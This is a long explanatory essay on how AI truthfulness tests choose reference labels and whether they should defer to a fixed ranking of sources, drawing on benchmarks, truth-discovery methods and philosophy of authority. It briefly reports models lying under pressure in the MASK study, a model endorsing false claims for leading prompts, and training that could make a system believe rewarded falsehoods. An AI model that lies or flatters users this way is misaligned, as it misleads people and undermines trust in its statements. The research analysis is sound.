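# Should tests of AI truthfulness defer to a fixed ranking of authoritative sources?

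## What does it mean for a truthfulness test to defer to ranked sources?

A truthfulness test measures how often an AI system's statements are true. Its builders collect questions or claims, record the system's answers and grade each answer against a reference label, which is the verdict (true, false or uncertain) they treat as correct. One way to get these labels is to rank sources in advance, with a national statistics office above a newspaper and the newspaper above a blog, for example, and then label each claim with the verdict of the highest-ranked source that has one. Much of the appeal is that two graders with the same ranking will reach the same labels. The worry is that a label will be wrong whenever the source that determined it is wrong.

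### One answer, several labels

Suppose a user asks an AI model how high Mount Everest is, and it answers "8,848 metres". Until December 2020 that was Nepal's official figure, while China's was 8,844.43 metres, which excluded the snow on the summit, according to The Independent's *Mount Everest ‘grows by nearly a metre’ as China and Nepal agree*. A grader who ranked Nepal's surveyors first would then have marked the answer true, while one who ranked China's first would have marked it false, by about three and a half metres. The New Daily (2020) also lists 8,850 metres, which a National Geographic Society team measured with GPS in 1999. The two governments then agreed on 8,848.86 metres, which made the model's answer 86 centimetres too low under either ranking.

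Some of this disagreement comes from the wording of the question. The height of the rock and the height of the snow are two quantities, and a more careful question would have specified one. Rewording can't remove the gap between Nepal's old figure and its new one. A grader can accept both figures by allowing a tolerance, but someone has to choose the tolerance, and many claims are not numbers. The builders can also drop the question, as *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of short factual questions, does when sources for a non-numerical answer conflict. The test is then cleaner but no longer covers the disputed cases.

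Before the agreement, Everest's height was a contested claim, meaning that competent or official sources disagreed about it at the time of the test. There was also a mild reversal in December 2020. A reversal is the later rejection of a verdict that a top-ranked study or institution had given.

### Truthfulness, honesty and faithfulness

A test builder might hope to escape the whole business of sources by measuring honesty instead. Truthfulness is how far a system's statements agree with how the world is. Honesty is how far they agree with what the system itself takes to be true. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a long proposal for standards on what AI systems may assert, put the difference in logical notation, where S is any statement:

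$$\text{Truthful} := \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{is true}(S))$$

$$\text{Honest} := \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$

They call a system undeluded if it believes only true things. An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful, since it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. An honest but deluded one can be wrong all day. (A system that never states anything satisfies both formulas, so a test also has to count how often the system answers.)

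Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built an honesty test along these lines. They ask a model about each proposition in a prompt that gives it a reason to misstate the fact, and again in several neutral questions without that pressure. If the model's neutral answers are consistent, they count as its belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicts that belief counts as a lie. To find out whether a model lied about the US poverty rate in 2020, for example, they needed its answers under both conditions and a reliable way to interpret them, but they didn't need an authority on poverty.

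Ren and colleagues scored accuracy, meaning whether the belief was correct, separately, and for that they did need a ground-truth figure (11.4%). Across 27 models available by early 2025, accuracy rose with the computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Developers who reported accuracy as honesty were therefore reporting the wrong thing. Ren and colleagues also left out propositions whose truth is subjective or widely debated, so we can learn little about contested claims even from their accuracy score.

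Testing for honesty can't replace testing for truthfulness, because a user who asks how high a mountain is gets no help from a sincere but wrong answer. Evans and colleagues also point out that it is often unclear what an AI system believes, or whether anything inside it should be called a belief. They add that a large system may produce a falsehood even though none of its parts contradicts its own beliefs, much as a company can deceive the public through a spokesperson who hasn't been told the truth. And if training rewards a falsehood while an honesty check penalizes statements the system doesn't believe, the system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood.

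Faithfulness to a document is another property, which people often confuse with truthfulness. A summary of the Chinese survey that gives 8,844.43 metres is faithful to the survey, and would be even if the surveyors had misread their instruments. The grader does not have to decide which source to believe, because the summary is checked only against the document.

### The top-source rule and its rivals

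To state the rule exactly, number the sources $s_1$ to $s_n$ from highest to lowest. On a claim $c$, each source either has a verdict $v_i(c)$, which may be true, false or uncertain, or is silent. The label $L(c)$ is the verdict of the first source that is not silent:

$$L(c) = v_k(c), \quad k = \min\{\, i : v_i(c) \neq \text{silent} \,\}$$

This is the top-source rule. Sources ranked below $s_k$ don't affect the label. If a claim is false according to the first source and true according to forty others, the label is "false", however good the forty are. This is because the ranking is fixed, meaning that someone sets the order in advance and applies it to every claim without looking at the evidence for that claim. The ranking may list institutions or kinds of document. It closely resembles the evidence hierarchy in medicine, which ranks kinds of study by strength, usually with reviews of randomised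 trials at the top.

Even this simple rule leaves test builders a choice about how to treat inconclusive findings. Suppose the top-ranked health agency has found the evidence on a treatment insufficient. As written, the rule labels the claim uncertain, even if lower-ranked sources give firm verdicts. A builder who treats the agency's finding as no verdict, and so relies on those lower-ranked sources, gets a different label from the same list.

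Database researchers studied this rule long before anyone applied it to language models. When two film databases give different years for the same film, a system that merges them has to decide what to record. Bleiholder and Naumann (2006) classify ways of doing this in *Conflict Handling Strategies in an Integrated Information System*. In the strategy they call "Trust your friends", the designer decides once which sources to trust and applies that decision to every value, whether or not the sources conflict. They class it as conflict avoidance. It is fast but loses precision because the system doesn't look at the other values. Their alternatives include majority vote ("Cry with the wolves") and taking the most recent value.

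Majority vote has the opposite defect, since it treats all sources as equally reliable. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes methods that weight each source by its estimated reliability. Because the reliabilities are unknown at first, these methods start with some weights, find the most likely answers by a weighted vote, give more weight to the sources that agreed with those answers, and repeat until the results settle.

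The survey gives an example with three sources for the birthplaces of six politicians. Sources 1 and 3 list Barack Obama's birthplace as Kenya, and only Source 2 lists Hawaii, so a majority vote gives Kenya. On the other five politicians, Source 2 agrees with at least one other source four times, Source 3 three times and Source 1 once. A method that takes this record into account can select Hawaii, depending on how it sets the weights. If the weights are simply those counts, Hawaii and Kenya tie at four each; if they are the squares of the counts, Hawaii wins by 16 to 10. Weighing sources therefore involves design choices that a builder can get wrong, but it lets a source gain or lose influence based on its record, which a fixed ranking does not.

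Li and colleagues also use Everest. Google's top results for its height included 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet. They treated 29,035, the most frequent, as the majority's error and Wikipedia's 29,029 as the truth. Five years later, Nepal and China adopted a height of 29,032 feet, which is three feet from both 29,035 and 29,029.

A grader can also use a ranking more loosely, as a starting point. The grader begins with the top source's verdict, then checks how the source reached it, how old it is, and whether a lower-ranked source has evidence that the top one never considered. For Everest in 2019, such a grader might start from Nepal's 8,848 metres, notice that China had measured the height of the rock and that some people suspected the 2015 earthquake had lowered the summit, and accept a range or write "uncertain". This takes far more labour per claim and lets in the grader's own prejudices,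 which a fixed ranking is meant to keep out.

### Truth-tracking and authority bias

Comparing these methods requires a standard for good labels beyond whether they happen to be right. The philosopher Nozick (1988) provides one in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, abridged from his 1981 book. On his account, a person's true belief is knowledge if two further conditions hold: the person would not believe the claim if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. The second condition adds something to already having a true belief because it also covers nearby situations. If things had gone a little differently but the claim were still true, the person would still have believed it. A belief that meets both conditions "tracks the truth".

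The same conditions can be applied to a test's label instead of a person's belief. The label "true" tracks the truth if it would have been different had the claim been false, and would have stayed the same had circumstances changed while the claim remained true. A competent survey of a mountain's height does well on both conditions. Had the summit been ten metres lower, the surveyors would have reported a lower figure, and a different crew or a cloudier week would have left the result much the same. An encyclopedia that copies the survey tracks the height only through the survey, and only if its editors update the entry when the survey changes.

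Nozick uses a case from Gilbert Harman to show why the second condition matters. A dictator is killed, and the newspapers report it in their first edition, but then all the country's media falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and goes on believing, correctly, that the dictator is dead. Nozick holds that this person does not know it, because he would have changed his mind like everyone else if he had heard the denials. Similarly, a test that ranks the leading newspaper first would change its label from right to wrong when the newspaper printed the denial, even though the dictator was still dead. If the regime ordered the denial, this is also a case of capture, in which a party controls a source, or the ranking itself, and changes its verdicts for reasons other than evidence. Under the top-source rule, a label can track the truth only as well as the source that supplies it, since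 no lower source can correct it.

Becker and Black, in *The resilience of sensitivity*, recount decades of counterexamples to sensitivity, as the first condition of Nozick's theory of knowledge is now usually called. The best-known objection is that the theory allows a person to know one thing, know that it entails another, and still fail to know the second. These objections matter little for grading, where the conditions serve as a standard for a method and need not define knowledge. Becker and Black also mention a version by Sherrilyn Roush that replaces the "if it were" clauses with conditional probabilities. A test builder can apply this version by requiring that the probability of the label "true" be high when a claim is true and low when it is false. The builder can estimate both probabilities for any source from a set of claims whose truth or falsity has since been established by other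 means.

Those numbers can also be used to distinguish trust from bias. Suppose a survey office gives the right verdict on nine in ten claims about heights, whether the claims are true or false, and a reader has no view beforehand. After hearing the office's verdict, the reader should be 90% confident in it. This is justified deference to authority. Authority bias is giving a claim more credence because of who says it than that speaker's reliability on the matter warrants. The reader would show this bias by being 99% confident in the verdict, or by placing the same 90% confidence in the office's opinions on tourism. Because reliability depends on the subject, a ranking that works well for heights may overrate the same institution elsewhere.

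The system under test is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% confidence are true. A well-calibrated system would give 90% confidence to the office's verdicts, but the top-source rule turns them into labels that the grader treats as certain.

### Credibility and truth

Evans and colleagues accepted that nobody knows everything that is true and that any mechanism for judging truth would make errors. Their standard therefore targets statements that some "ground truth process", such as a panel of experts or a prediction market, would judge unacceptably likely to be false. A critic of the proposal argued from the same premise that the standard may aim at truth, but in practice it requires statements to pass the process, which should be called credibility. In the critic's view, calling it truthfulness confuses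 the goal with a measurable proxy, and developers trying to meet the standard will optimize for that proxy.

This seems right, although the gap varies. It nearly vanishes for arithmetic, which a grader can check by doing the sum. But if the survey office is right on 900 of 1,000 claims about heights, a system that copied it would score 100%, while a system that knew every height would score 90%.

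Any reference might be wrong, so that possibility is not an objection to the top-source rule in particular. It is more useful to ask which reference errs least and how its errors are found. In *DeepFact* (2026), an automated fact-checker disagreed with the labels of an existing benchmark, Factcheck-Bench, on 36 of 200 claims. The researchers reviewed the 36 by hand and attributed 32 to probable noise in the labels, including claims too ambiguous or subjective to have a clear label. They were judging their own checker, so 32 may be too high. Still, comparing the labels with other evidence revealed the problems.

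The top-source rule never prompts that comparison, because it counts any disagreement with the top source as a mistake. Its errors also differ from a tired annotator's, which are scattered and lower every system's score by about the same amount. When the top source makes a false claim, every label based on that claim is wrong in the same direction, and a system that repeats the mistake gains an advantage over one that doesn't.

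## Where do truthfulness tests get their right answers?

Few well-known tests rank their sources and take the top one's answer as correct. In most, people look up the answer, other people check it, and the builders drop the question if the checkers or their sources disagree. Two designs come much closer to a fixed source ranking. A 2023 Google proposal would grade models on their agreement with certified fact-checkers, and a 2025 medical test takes its grading criteria from a clinical guideline and the studies behind it.

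### Answers from the test's own authors

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people would answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. They also wrote true and false reference answers and attached a supporting source, such as a Wikipedia page, to each question. A claim counted as true only if it was literally true, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counted as false. They decided what the evidence supported question by question, without following a fixed ranking of sources.

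To estimate how often an outsider would disagree with their labels, the authors showed one researcher 100 of the questions, each with a true and a false answer, and the researcher disagreed on 7%. A second researcher answered 250 questions with internet access, and the authors marked 6% of those answers false. They suspected, plausibly, that some of these disagreements were the outsiders' mistakes, perhaps for lack of time. But the second researcher's answers also served as the human baseline of 94%, against 58% for the best model of the day, so any errors in the labels understated the human's accuracy.

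### Short questions with one answer

OpenAI's SimpleQA relies on agreement between two people instead of the authors' judgement. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had one person write a question and an answer, with a link to a supporting page. Another person answered the question without seeing the first answer. The question was kept only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites. The rules gave no website priority, but Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, and a second website adds little evidence if it copied Wikipedia.

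A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions. After Wei and colleagues set aside grading errors and this person's own mistakes, they found that 28 disagreements came from real faults in the data, so they estimated the test's error rate at about 3%. Some of the faults arose because reputable sources contradict each other. For example, History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, a conflict that a fixed ranking of sources would have hidden.

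*SimpleQA Verified*, in which Google researchers cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions, found a higher rate of problems. When they compared sources for the 1,218 questions still left at that stage, they removed 145, about 12%, because the question was ambiguous or its sources did not support a single answer. The rate is probably higher partly because they had been favouring questions that leading models got wrong. A well-informed model will "fail" a question whose label is wrong, so this selection tends to keep questions with wrong labels.

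The same model scored higher after these repairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0 to 56.5 when the researchers removed the 145 questions, and to 58.4 when they accepted a range for numerical answers, such as 8,199 to 8,365 for a count of 8,282 United Nations volunteers. On the finished test it led GPT-5 by 3.3 points, less than the 4.4 points it had gained from the repairs, though GPT-5 presumably gained from them too.

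Google's FACTS suite averages four tests into one score. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, Grounding, as a check on whether a response sticks to a supplied document. A quarter of the score therefore measures faithfulness rather than truthfulness. Another test, Multimodal, uses questions about images, for which human annotators listed the facts a good answer should contain.

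The Parametric test, which asks models to answer 2,104 questions from memory, requires a Wikipedia page to support each correct answer, but that support is not sufficient. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to search, produced a candidate answer to each question, and the researchers kept only the answers that a Wikipedia page supported. Three human annotators then checked each answer against the web as a whole. They rated an answer inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it or the topic was disputed, and then corrected or dropped the question. They also dropped any question for which they could find no supporting Wikipedia page. Cheng and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers have probably trained every language model on it, not because of its accuracy. A wrong answer therefore suggests poor recall rather than a gap in the training data.

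The Search test lets models use a search engine. Three of its four groups of questions came from Wikipedia or Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of linked facts, and people wrote the fourth. Three raters checked every answer with Google Search. The test includes only questions for which all three judged the answer correct and unlikely to change within five years, and found no other possible answer.

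Unlike SimpleQA's annotators, the Parametric annotators in FACTS saw the candidate answer before they judged it. This is a weakness because it is easier to find support for a given answer than to arrive at it independently. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the responses, including its own. Cheng and colleagues got the same ranking of models when they added models from OpenAI and xAI as graders. That is reassuring about the grading, but it doesn't check whether the labels are correct.

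All these short-answer tests handle disagreement mainly by removing disputed questions. The remaining labels are probably good, and any sensible ranking of sources would give the same answer for most of them. But the tests can't show how a model handles contested claims, where the choice of ranking matters.

### One fact at a time

Longer answers need another method, because nobody can write a reference label in advance for every sentence a model might produce. Fact-by-fact checkers split a response into claims and look each one up. *FactBench* (2024) compared models using three such checkers, including FActScore and SAFE. FActScore looks for support in Wikipedia, while SAFE queries a search engine and has a language model judge the claim from the results.

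A checker that consults only Wikipedia applies a ranking with a single entry. Its designer has to decide how to score claims that Wikipedia doesn't cover, and marking them down would penalize true statements about obscure subjects. A checker that uses search also depends on a ranking, because the search engine determines which pages the judging model reads. That ranking changes from claim to claim and month to month, and the test's builders do not control it.

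### Physicians and clinical guidelines

A good medical answer includes advice as well as facts, so HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, uses rubrics that list what a response should contain or avoid. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the rubrics. A language model, GPT-4.1, judges whether a response meets each criterion. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that, on five of seven themes, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician agreed with colleagues.

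*Medmarks* describes HealthBench's accuracy criterion as factual correctness and alignment with medical consensus. These usually agree, but when the consensus is wrong, no answer can satisfy both, and the physicians who wrote the rubric probably share the mistaken view.

Physicians also disagree about the grading. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, usually two to a case. In 22.5% of cases, the physicians split over whether a response met a criterion. The identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few unusual physicians do not explain the splits. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect.

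Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify HealthBench's criteria, and about 70% were classified as normative, meaning that they concern what a good response ought to do. The 22.5% figure is therefore not the share of false medical facts in HealthBench. The newer *HealthBench Professional*, which covers clinicians' own questions, has at least three physicians write and revise each rubric over three phases, so some of the argument happens before grading. It has 525 cases, and *InclusionMed* (2026) was using it to compare medical models in November 2026.

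*Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) argues that HealthBench's reliance on physicians' opinions risks building in regional biases and the habits of individual clinicians, particularly for poorer countries. It proposes tying scores to clinical guidelines and giving more weight to stronger evidence, as rated by GRADE, a widely used system for assessing how certain medical evidence is. Local context could override the guidelines, so the scheme is not quite a fixed ranking.

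*GAPS* (2025) comes close to deferring to a fixed ranking of sources. Chen, Sun and colleagues started with a single American guideline on lung cancer, followed its citations back three steps, and froze the resulting collection. To write the rubric for a question, an AI agent searches the collection for guidelines first, then systematic reviews, then randomised trials, then observational studies. If the findings conflict, the agent records the conflict and gives priority to the higher tier, as long as the evidence concerns the right kind of patient. The agent also notes how certain the evidence is, which a rule of simply following the top source would leave out.

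The published sample has 92 questions and 1,691 rubric items. Chen and colleagues left out papers that cite the guideline, to preserve its original evidence base. This makes the test reproducible, but if a later trial overturned one of the guideline's recommendations, the label could not change until someone rebuilt the collection around a new edition.

### Trusted source alignment

*GAPS* ranks documents within one specialty. Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) made the most explicit proposal to grade models against trusted publishers in general, in *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*. They define trusted source alignment as a model's tendency to agree with trusted publishers when a matter is uncertain or controversial. One of their examples is whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. They considered TruthfulQA unsuitable for measuring this tendency because common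 sense is enough to settle its questions.

FactCheckQA, a dataset by Bashlovkina and colleagues, contains 20,871 claims from fact-checking articles. Journalists tend to choose claims that are disputed but checkable, and each article comes with a verdict. To decide which publishers to trust, Bashlovkina and colleagues relied on the International Fact-Checking Network, whose certified members are assessed every year for non-partisanship, fairness and openness about sources, funding and methods. These standards cover how a publisher works, but they don't measure how often its verdicts are correct.

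Fact-checkers word their verdicts freely, and the researchers sorted them with simple rules. They labelled a claim false if its verdict contained "false" or "scam", and true if it contained "correct", unless the phrase was "not correct". This produced 12,515 false claims, 1,710 true ones and 6,646 labelled "other". The "other" claims include satire, outdated truths and mixtures of true and false, and the main test leaves them out.

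The model must answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether each claim is true. The prompt also gives the date of the article and the publisher's country, because these can change the answer. For example, "Both female Prime Ministers have been Conservatives" was true in Britain in 2019 but false in 2023.

Since false claims outnumber true ones by about seven to one, a model that always answered "no" would be right 88% of the time. To remove this advantage, Bashlovkina and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of true claims that the model accepts and the share of false claims that it rejects:

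$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{true claims accepted}}{\text{all true claims}} + \frac{\text{false claims rejected}}{\text{all false claims}}\right)$$

Always answering "no" scores 0.5 on this measure, the same as guessing. The test covered three sizes of PaLM-2, a Google model that newer ones have since replaced. The smallest scored 0.51, the middle one 0.72 and the largest 0.80. The smallest accepted 5% of the true claims and rejected 96% of the false ones, while the largest accepted 83% and rejected 77%. On plain accuracy, the smallest model would have beaten the largest, roughly 85% to 78%.

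The wording of the prompt also mattered. The middle model accepted 67% of the true claims when asked neutrally, 56% when the user sounded sceptical, and 97% when the user asked it to explain why the claim was true. When asked to write a short article on a false claim, it went along with the claim 90% of the time. The scores above therefore apply to neutral questions, and the same model could do much worse with a user who had already made up their mind.

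The certificate creates a two-level ranking of certified and uncertified publishers. Uncertified publishers have no influence on the labels. Each claim gets its label from the one article it came from, and there is no procedure for resolving disagreements between certified fact-checkers. Bashlovkina and colleagues acknowledged that "even trusted publishers make mistakes", and drew trusted source alignment as a region that extends slightly beyond truthfulness. They also thought that the list of trusted sources should ideally come from a consensus among publishers rather than one organisation's certificate.

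To estimate a model's truthfulness from a score of 0.80, a reader would need to know how often the fact-checkers were wrong and whether the model disagreed with them in those cases.

### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues proposed institutions, while the others built datasets. The standard in *Truthful AI* rules out "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. An AI model that gave Everest's height as 8,848 metres in 2019 would not have been negligent, even though Nepal and China later adopted a higher figure. A true-or-false label can't distinguish an excusable mistake like this from a negligent one.

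They suggested two kinds of body to apply the standard. Adjudication bodies would rule on challenged statements, and certification bodies would assess whether a whole system was reliably truthful. Industry or government could run these bodies, and the minimum standard could rise as systems improved.

Evans and colleagues also warned that political interests could capture such bodies and use them for propaganda or censorship. Even without capture, an official arbiter might entrench current opinion and make errors harder to correct. They therefore wanted AI systems to be free to propose unconventional theories, and adjudicators not to be tied too closely to precedent. A fixed source ranking is hard to reconcile with the second recommendation, because it applies an order settled earlier to each new claim.

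### What developers ask of their own models

Developers publish norms for how their models should treat the truth, and these do not always match what tests reward. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. Its section on honesty, which the blogger thezvi discusses in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, says the models should be calibrated as well as truthful.

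OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules of an earlier version, including "Assume an objective point of view" and a separate rule on presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion.

Calibration and objectivity don't determine which source a test builder should consult, and both can conflict with the top-source rule. Suppose a health agency has declared a treatment effective and several good trials have since found no effect. A calibrated model would lower its confidence in the treatment, and an objective one would mention the trials. If the agency ranked first, a test using the top-source rule would mark down any model that concluded the treatment probably doesn't work.

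### The designs side by side

| Design | Source of the label | Fixed or revisable | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, by Lin and colleagues | The authors' judgement, with a supporting source for each question | Fixed at release | The authors decide |
| *SimpleQA Verified* | Web sources, mostly found by two people for SimpleQA, then rechecked | Fixed, after one round of corrections | Builders correct the label, allow a range or drop the question |
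| FACTS Parametric, by Cheng and colleagues | Three annotators, with a supporting Wikipedia page required | Fixed; questions limited to stable facts | Annotators correct or drop the question |
| FACTS Search, by Cheng and colleagues | Question writers, Wikipedia or the Knowledge Graph, then three raters | Fixed; answers should hold for five years | Builders drop the question unless all three raters approve |
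| Fact-by-fact checkers | Wikipedia or search results at the time of grading | Changes with the reference | The judging model decides from what it retrieves |
| HealthBench | Physicians' rubrics | Fixed at release | Several physicians validate the consensus criteria |
| Chen and colleagues' *GAPS* | One guideline and the literature behind it, in ranked tiers | Frozen until someone rebuilds it | The higher tier takes priority if it fits the patient |
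| FactCheckQA, by Bashlovkina and colleagues | One certified fact-checker per claim | Tied to the article's date; builders can add new claims | No procedure for conflicts; the main test omits mixed verdicts |
| *Truthful AI*, by Evans and colleagues (proposal) | Adjudication bodies | Revisable, with little weight on precedent | The body rules when someone challenges a statement |

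## When is following the highest-ranked source the best policy?

Few tests apply a fixed source ranking, but following the highest-ranked source has practical advantages over the methods most tests use. Anyone with the published list can check a label, so a developer whose model scored badly can look for mistakes and, if there are none, can object only to the list itself. Grading also takes less work. If the first source has a verdict, the grader doesn't need to consult the second, whereas a grader who weighs sources needs a verdict from each of them and some idea of how reliable each one is.

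The rule also keeps the grader's opinions out of the labels. Suppose a grader who dislikes the government has to label the claim that unemployment fell last year. If she can weigh the sources herself, she can find reasons to trust the think tank that says it rose, but her politics make no difference if the list puts the statistics office first. Whoever drew up the list has politics too, and may have put a friendly institution at the top. But critics can see and attack that one decision much more easily than a thousand small judgements about individual claims.

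Repetition doesn't affect the rule either. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network called Pravda that published more than 3.6 million articles in a year to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers directly. A grader who counted web pages would give these articles great weight, but under the top-source rule they have none as long as a higher-ranked source has a verdict. This protection is useful in tests of language models because repetition can shift the models' own preferences among sources.

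### Better and worse sources

A ranking is useful only if sources differ in quality and people can tell which are better. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) offers some evidence that the difference matters. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, supplied 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. The researchers turned each story into a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?"), and put all 30 to six popular chatbots in July 2026. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries above search results did worse, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed more often than they succeeded.

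Anthropic's Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in answers that succeeded. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. Both findings are consistent with bad sources causing bad answers. However, a story that few reliable outlets have covered may be hard for other reasons too, and 30 questions is a small sample.

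A ranking helps only if the grader knows which source made each claim. One question in the NPR test was about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, but the magazine had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video imitating the magazine. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that NewsGuard had earlier found chatbots confusing long-established publications with Russian lookalikes. A grader who made the same mistake would give a forgery the rank of the publication it imitates.

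Businesses also write pages for search engines and chatbots to find. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (2026) reports on 540 queries to six chatbots, such as whether stem cells can cure Alzheimer's disease. Of the 5,025 links in the answers, 23.4% led to businesses selling treatments and 3.7% to governments and other public institutions. The commercial share ranged from 0.8% for Grok to 53% for Meta's Llama. About one in six of the commercial links led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, an autism therapy that none of the questions mentioned. The researchers believe these clinics had created pages about stem cells just to appear in related searches.

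The study counted links, so it doesn't measure how often the answers were false. But a clinic that sells an unproven treatment has an obvious reason to exaggerate its benefits. Ranking health agencies above clinics would stop clinics from determining the label on any claim an agency had addressed.

People also largely agree about which news sites are reliable. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 websites. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. After the researchers estimated the missing ratings, a single underlying score accounted for 68% of the variation. However, the six sets are not fully independent, because one of them, the Iffy index, consists of sites to which another, Media Bias/Fact Check,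 had given a low credibility rating. Lin, Lasser and colleagues also acknowledge that experts who agree about journalistic standards may share blind spots.

The agreement is also of limited use to the top-source rule, which needs an exact order. *The New York Times* scored far higher than the conspiracy site Before It's News in every rating set that covered both. But Media Bias/Fact Check gave *USA Today* 0.92 and *The New York Times* 0.83, while a panel of eight professional fact-checkers gave *USA Today* 0.73 and *The New York Times* 1.00. If the two newspapers disagreed about a claim, its label would depend on whose ratings the builder had used. The ratings are therefore a good reason to exclude the worst sites, but a weaker reason to let the best site overrule the second best.

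### Letting an authority replace one's own reasons

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, gave a more general argument for complete deference. He imagined someone deciding whether to sell some shares, whose only knowledge of a financial expert is that she makes the right decision more often than he does. Raz argued that this person should follow the expert every time, because that is the only way to match her error rate. If he instead forms his own view and then gives hers some extra weight, his error rate falls to hers where he ends up siding with her, but stays at his own where he still overrules her.

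Suppose, for example, that the expert is right 90% of the time and the investor 70%, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 63% of cases and both are wrong in 3%. They disagree in the other 34%, made up of 27% where the expert is right and 7% where the investor is right. If he always follows her, he is right in 63% + 27% = 90% of cases. If he follows her in half of their disagreements and the investor in the other half, he is right in 63% + 13.5% + 3.5% = 80%.

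Linda Zagzebski extended the argument from decisions to beliefs in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. In her view, an authority's testimony pre-empts a person's other reasons, meaning that it replaces them instead of being weighed with them. The person still has the other reasons but does not use them, just as a driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light without considering how much of a hurry she is in. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. People who have to predict the colour tend to say "green" about 75% of the time, which makes them right about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time.

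Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that this argument doesn't require the authority to replace other reasons. A person could weigh all the reasons and give the authority's word so much weight that it always prevails, with exactly the same results. She also proposes policies that she thinks would do better than complete deference, such as following the authority except when one knows, or is certain, that it is wrong. Zagzebski's own example is a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. A patient who has put all his other reasons aside has no way to notice that this is absurd.

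Lackey would treat experts as advisers, as a jury does when it hears one expert witness from each side. She also says that people who defer completely to an authority collect no other evidence, so they have nothing else to rely on if they later lose faith in it. A test builder who recorded only the top source's verdicts could face the same problem after learning that the source was unreliable.

Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* argues that pre-emption is less mysterious than Lackey suggests. If a colleague says that the widgets on a table are under a red light, their red appearance stops being a reason to think they are red. Grundmann thinks an expert's verdict does something similar to a layperson's own reasons, because the expert has normally considered them already. He also doubts that outrage at an expert's verdict is a good guide to whether it is wrong. For example, a student in an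 introductory logic course may be sure that an argument is invalid when his instructor knows it is valid.

Lackey's exceptions therefore improve on complete deference only if, when a layperson feels sure, the layperson is right more often than the expert. This is plausible in the example of 4,000 pills an hour but much less plausible in logic.

Even if Grundmann is right, his argument supports only part of the top-source rule. It concerns a layperson's reasons within the expert's field, so it supports keeping a grader's hunches out of the label, but not ignoring other experts. Jäger (2022) notes in *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the debate, that Grundmann lets laypeople reject an authority's claim because other authorities disagree. A grader following the top-source rule does not learn of that disagreement.

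Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts that people should often defer in this way but rejects the argument from the shares, because someone deciding what to believe can suspend judgement, whereas an investor either sells or doesn't. In the numerical example, an investor who always believed the expert would hold a false belief in 10% of cases. If he suspended judgement whenever they disagreed, he would hold a false belief in only 3% of cases, but he would hold a true one in only 63% and no belief in 34%.

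Whether to suspend judgement depends on how bad a false belief is. If a true belief counts +1 and suspended judgement 0, suspending is better once a false belief counts about −4 or worse. False beliefs are often that bad for a test builder, because a wrong label penalizes the models that got the claim right, and she can instead label the claim uncertain or drop it.

### How much should each source count?

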